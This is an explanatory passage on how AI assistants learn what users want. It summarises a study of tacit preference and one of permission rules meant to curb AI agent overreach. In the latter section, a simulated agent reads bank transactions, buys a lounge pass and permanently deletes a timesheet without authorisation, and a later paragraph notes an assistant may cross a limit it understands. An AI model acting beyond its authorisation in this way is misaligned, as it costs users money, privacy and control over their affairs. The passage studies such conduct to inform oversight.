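Some of what people want may be missing from any description. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and fiction, with records of which ones people had accepted, rewarded or voted for. They compared three ways to predict those judgements in 42 tasks.

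The first kind of model used only verifiable features, which a program can check, such as whether software passes its tests. The second added articulable criteria, which a language model can apply from a written description, such as whether a proof justifies each step. The third also learned directly from the texts and people's judgements of them. If the third predicted better than the second, it had learned something the written criteria missed.

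In one task, the models had to tell which stories readers had voted for. Given a popular story and a less popular one, the model with written criteria ranked the popular one higher 66.5% of the time, and the full model did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the criteria accounted for:

(66.5 − 50) ÷ (79.2 − 50) ≈ 57%

of what the full model could predict. The share was at least 85% for software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% for humour, fiction and academic peer review. Adding criteria, improving their wording and using stronger models to apply them didn't close the gap. It tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement.

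Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't state. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that their gap measures tacit knowledge, although they rule out several other explanations. Two readers often found the texts with a large gap clear, surprising or original, qualities that are easier to notice than to define. The study also covers only preferences that many people share and treats purely personal taste as noise, so it doesn't show how fully one manager could put into words what she wants from a report.

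It does give a reason to be cautious with written criteria. The manager might ask for a short, accurate and well-organised report, receive one, and still dislike it. An assistant could learn more by showing her two versions of the opening page and asking which she prefers. For work where the gap is large, Spangher and colleagues recommend considering whether to leave the judgement to people.

### Rules written in advance

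Instead of answering questions one at a time, the manager could write general rules about what the assistant may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect people. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

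One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model allowed eight actions that the tasks required and referred the other ten to the person. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
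|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected against overreach. After adjustment for differences between the actions, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than those with a model reviewer. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but didn't reliably save time when Yan included the time spent writing them.

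Overly generous rules rarely caused the agent to overstep. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the overreach the agent asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan's study can't show why they approved so many. The group saw requests only for actions covered by their "ask" rules, so the approval rates in the table are based on different sets of requests.

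Yan also recruited more people for this group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar among those recruited earlier. The day was simulated, so no real money or messages were at risk.

Approving an action outside the original task isn't always a mistake. In the group that approved everything, 88% agreed when the agent offered to phone the airport to confirm the flight. They hadn't asked for the call, but many may have wanted it once the agent suggested it. Yan's measure still counts the call as overreach because the task hadn't authorized it.

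Still, the study shows that an "ask" rule settles little in advance. If the manager already knows that the assistant should never permanently delete shared files, she should choose "never". Private information was a clear case for "never" in the simulated day, since none of the tasks required access to it, but only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule. The others may have hesitated because they had to set a general rule without knowing what cases would come up.

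A rule also needs something to interpret it. Yan built a separate program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to block 14% of the tools the rules should have covered.

### Checks the manager can run

Before relying on the assistant's user model, the manager can test whether it contains anything specific to her. She could hold back twenty of her recent editing decisions and have the assistant predict them with her record, then with a colleague's record, then by choosing whatever most managers would do. The last method provides a baseline, since a program that guesses the same answer for everyone can score well. If the assistant predicts no better with her record than with her colleague's, it has probably learned about managers in general. If it predicts better, it has learned something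 about her, but that could as easily be a habit or a recurring mistake as something she wants.

Unfamiliar situations are a harder test. She could ask the assistant to prepare a report for auditors, or tell it that the new director likes detail, and see whether it changes the right things. Success would suggest that it has learned some of her reasons as well as her habits. But she can test only the situations she thinks of, and success with reports is little evidence of success with folders. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their models on new choices of the same kind and didn't study whether preferences learned in one domain would apply in another.

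The manager can also have the assistant restate the goal and its limits before it acts. The assistant should say exactly what it will do to the drafts and what it will leave alone, as in "I won't touch your colleagues' six files", so that she can reject anything specific that is wrong. "I'll tidy the folder" would be useless, because it fits every reading of her message.

Even if the restatement is correct, the assistant may not keep to it, since a system can understand a limit and still cross it. She may also agree to the restatement without reading it closely. Zheng and colleagues studied questions rather than restatements, but feeling understood could have the same effect here, making her less likely to check the finished work. It would be safer for her or a colleague to compare the folder with the restatement afterwards.

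None of these checks can reveal an intent that the manager hasn't formed yet. Suppose she hasn't decided what to do with the appendix to the quarterly report. If the assistant writes "I'll remove the appendix" and she agrees, it has her permission, but she may have decided only because it raised the subject, and she might have agreed just as readily to keep the appendix.

The assistant can still help her decide by explaining what she would lose by cutting the appendix, offering both versions, or leaving the appendix in place until she has read the rest. It should record her choice as a decision about this report only, and ask again next quarter because her reasons may be different.
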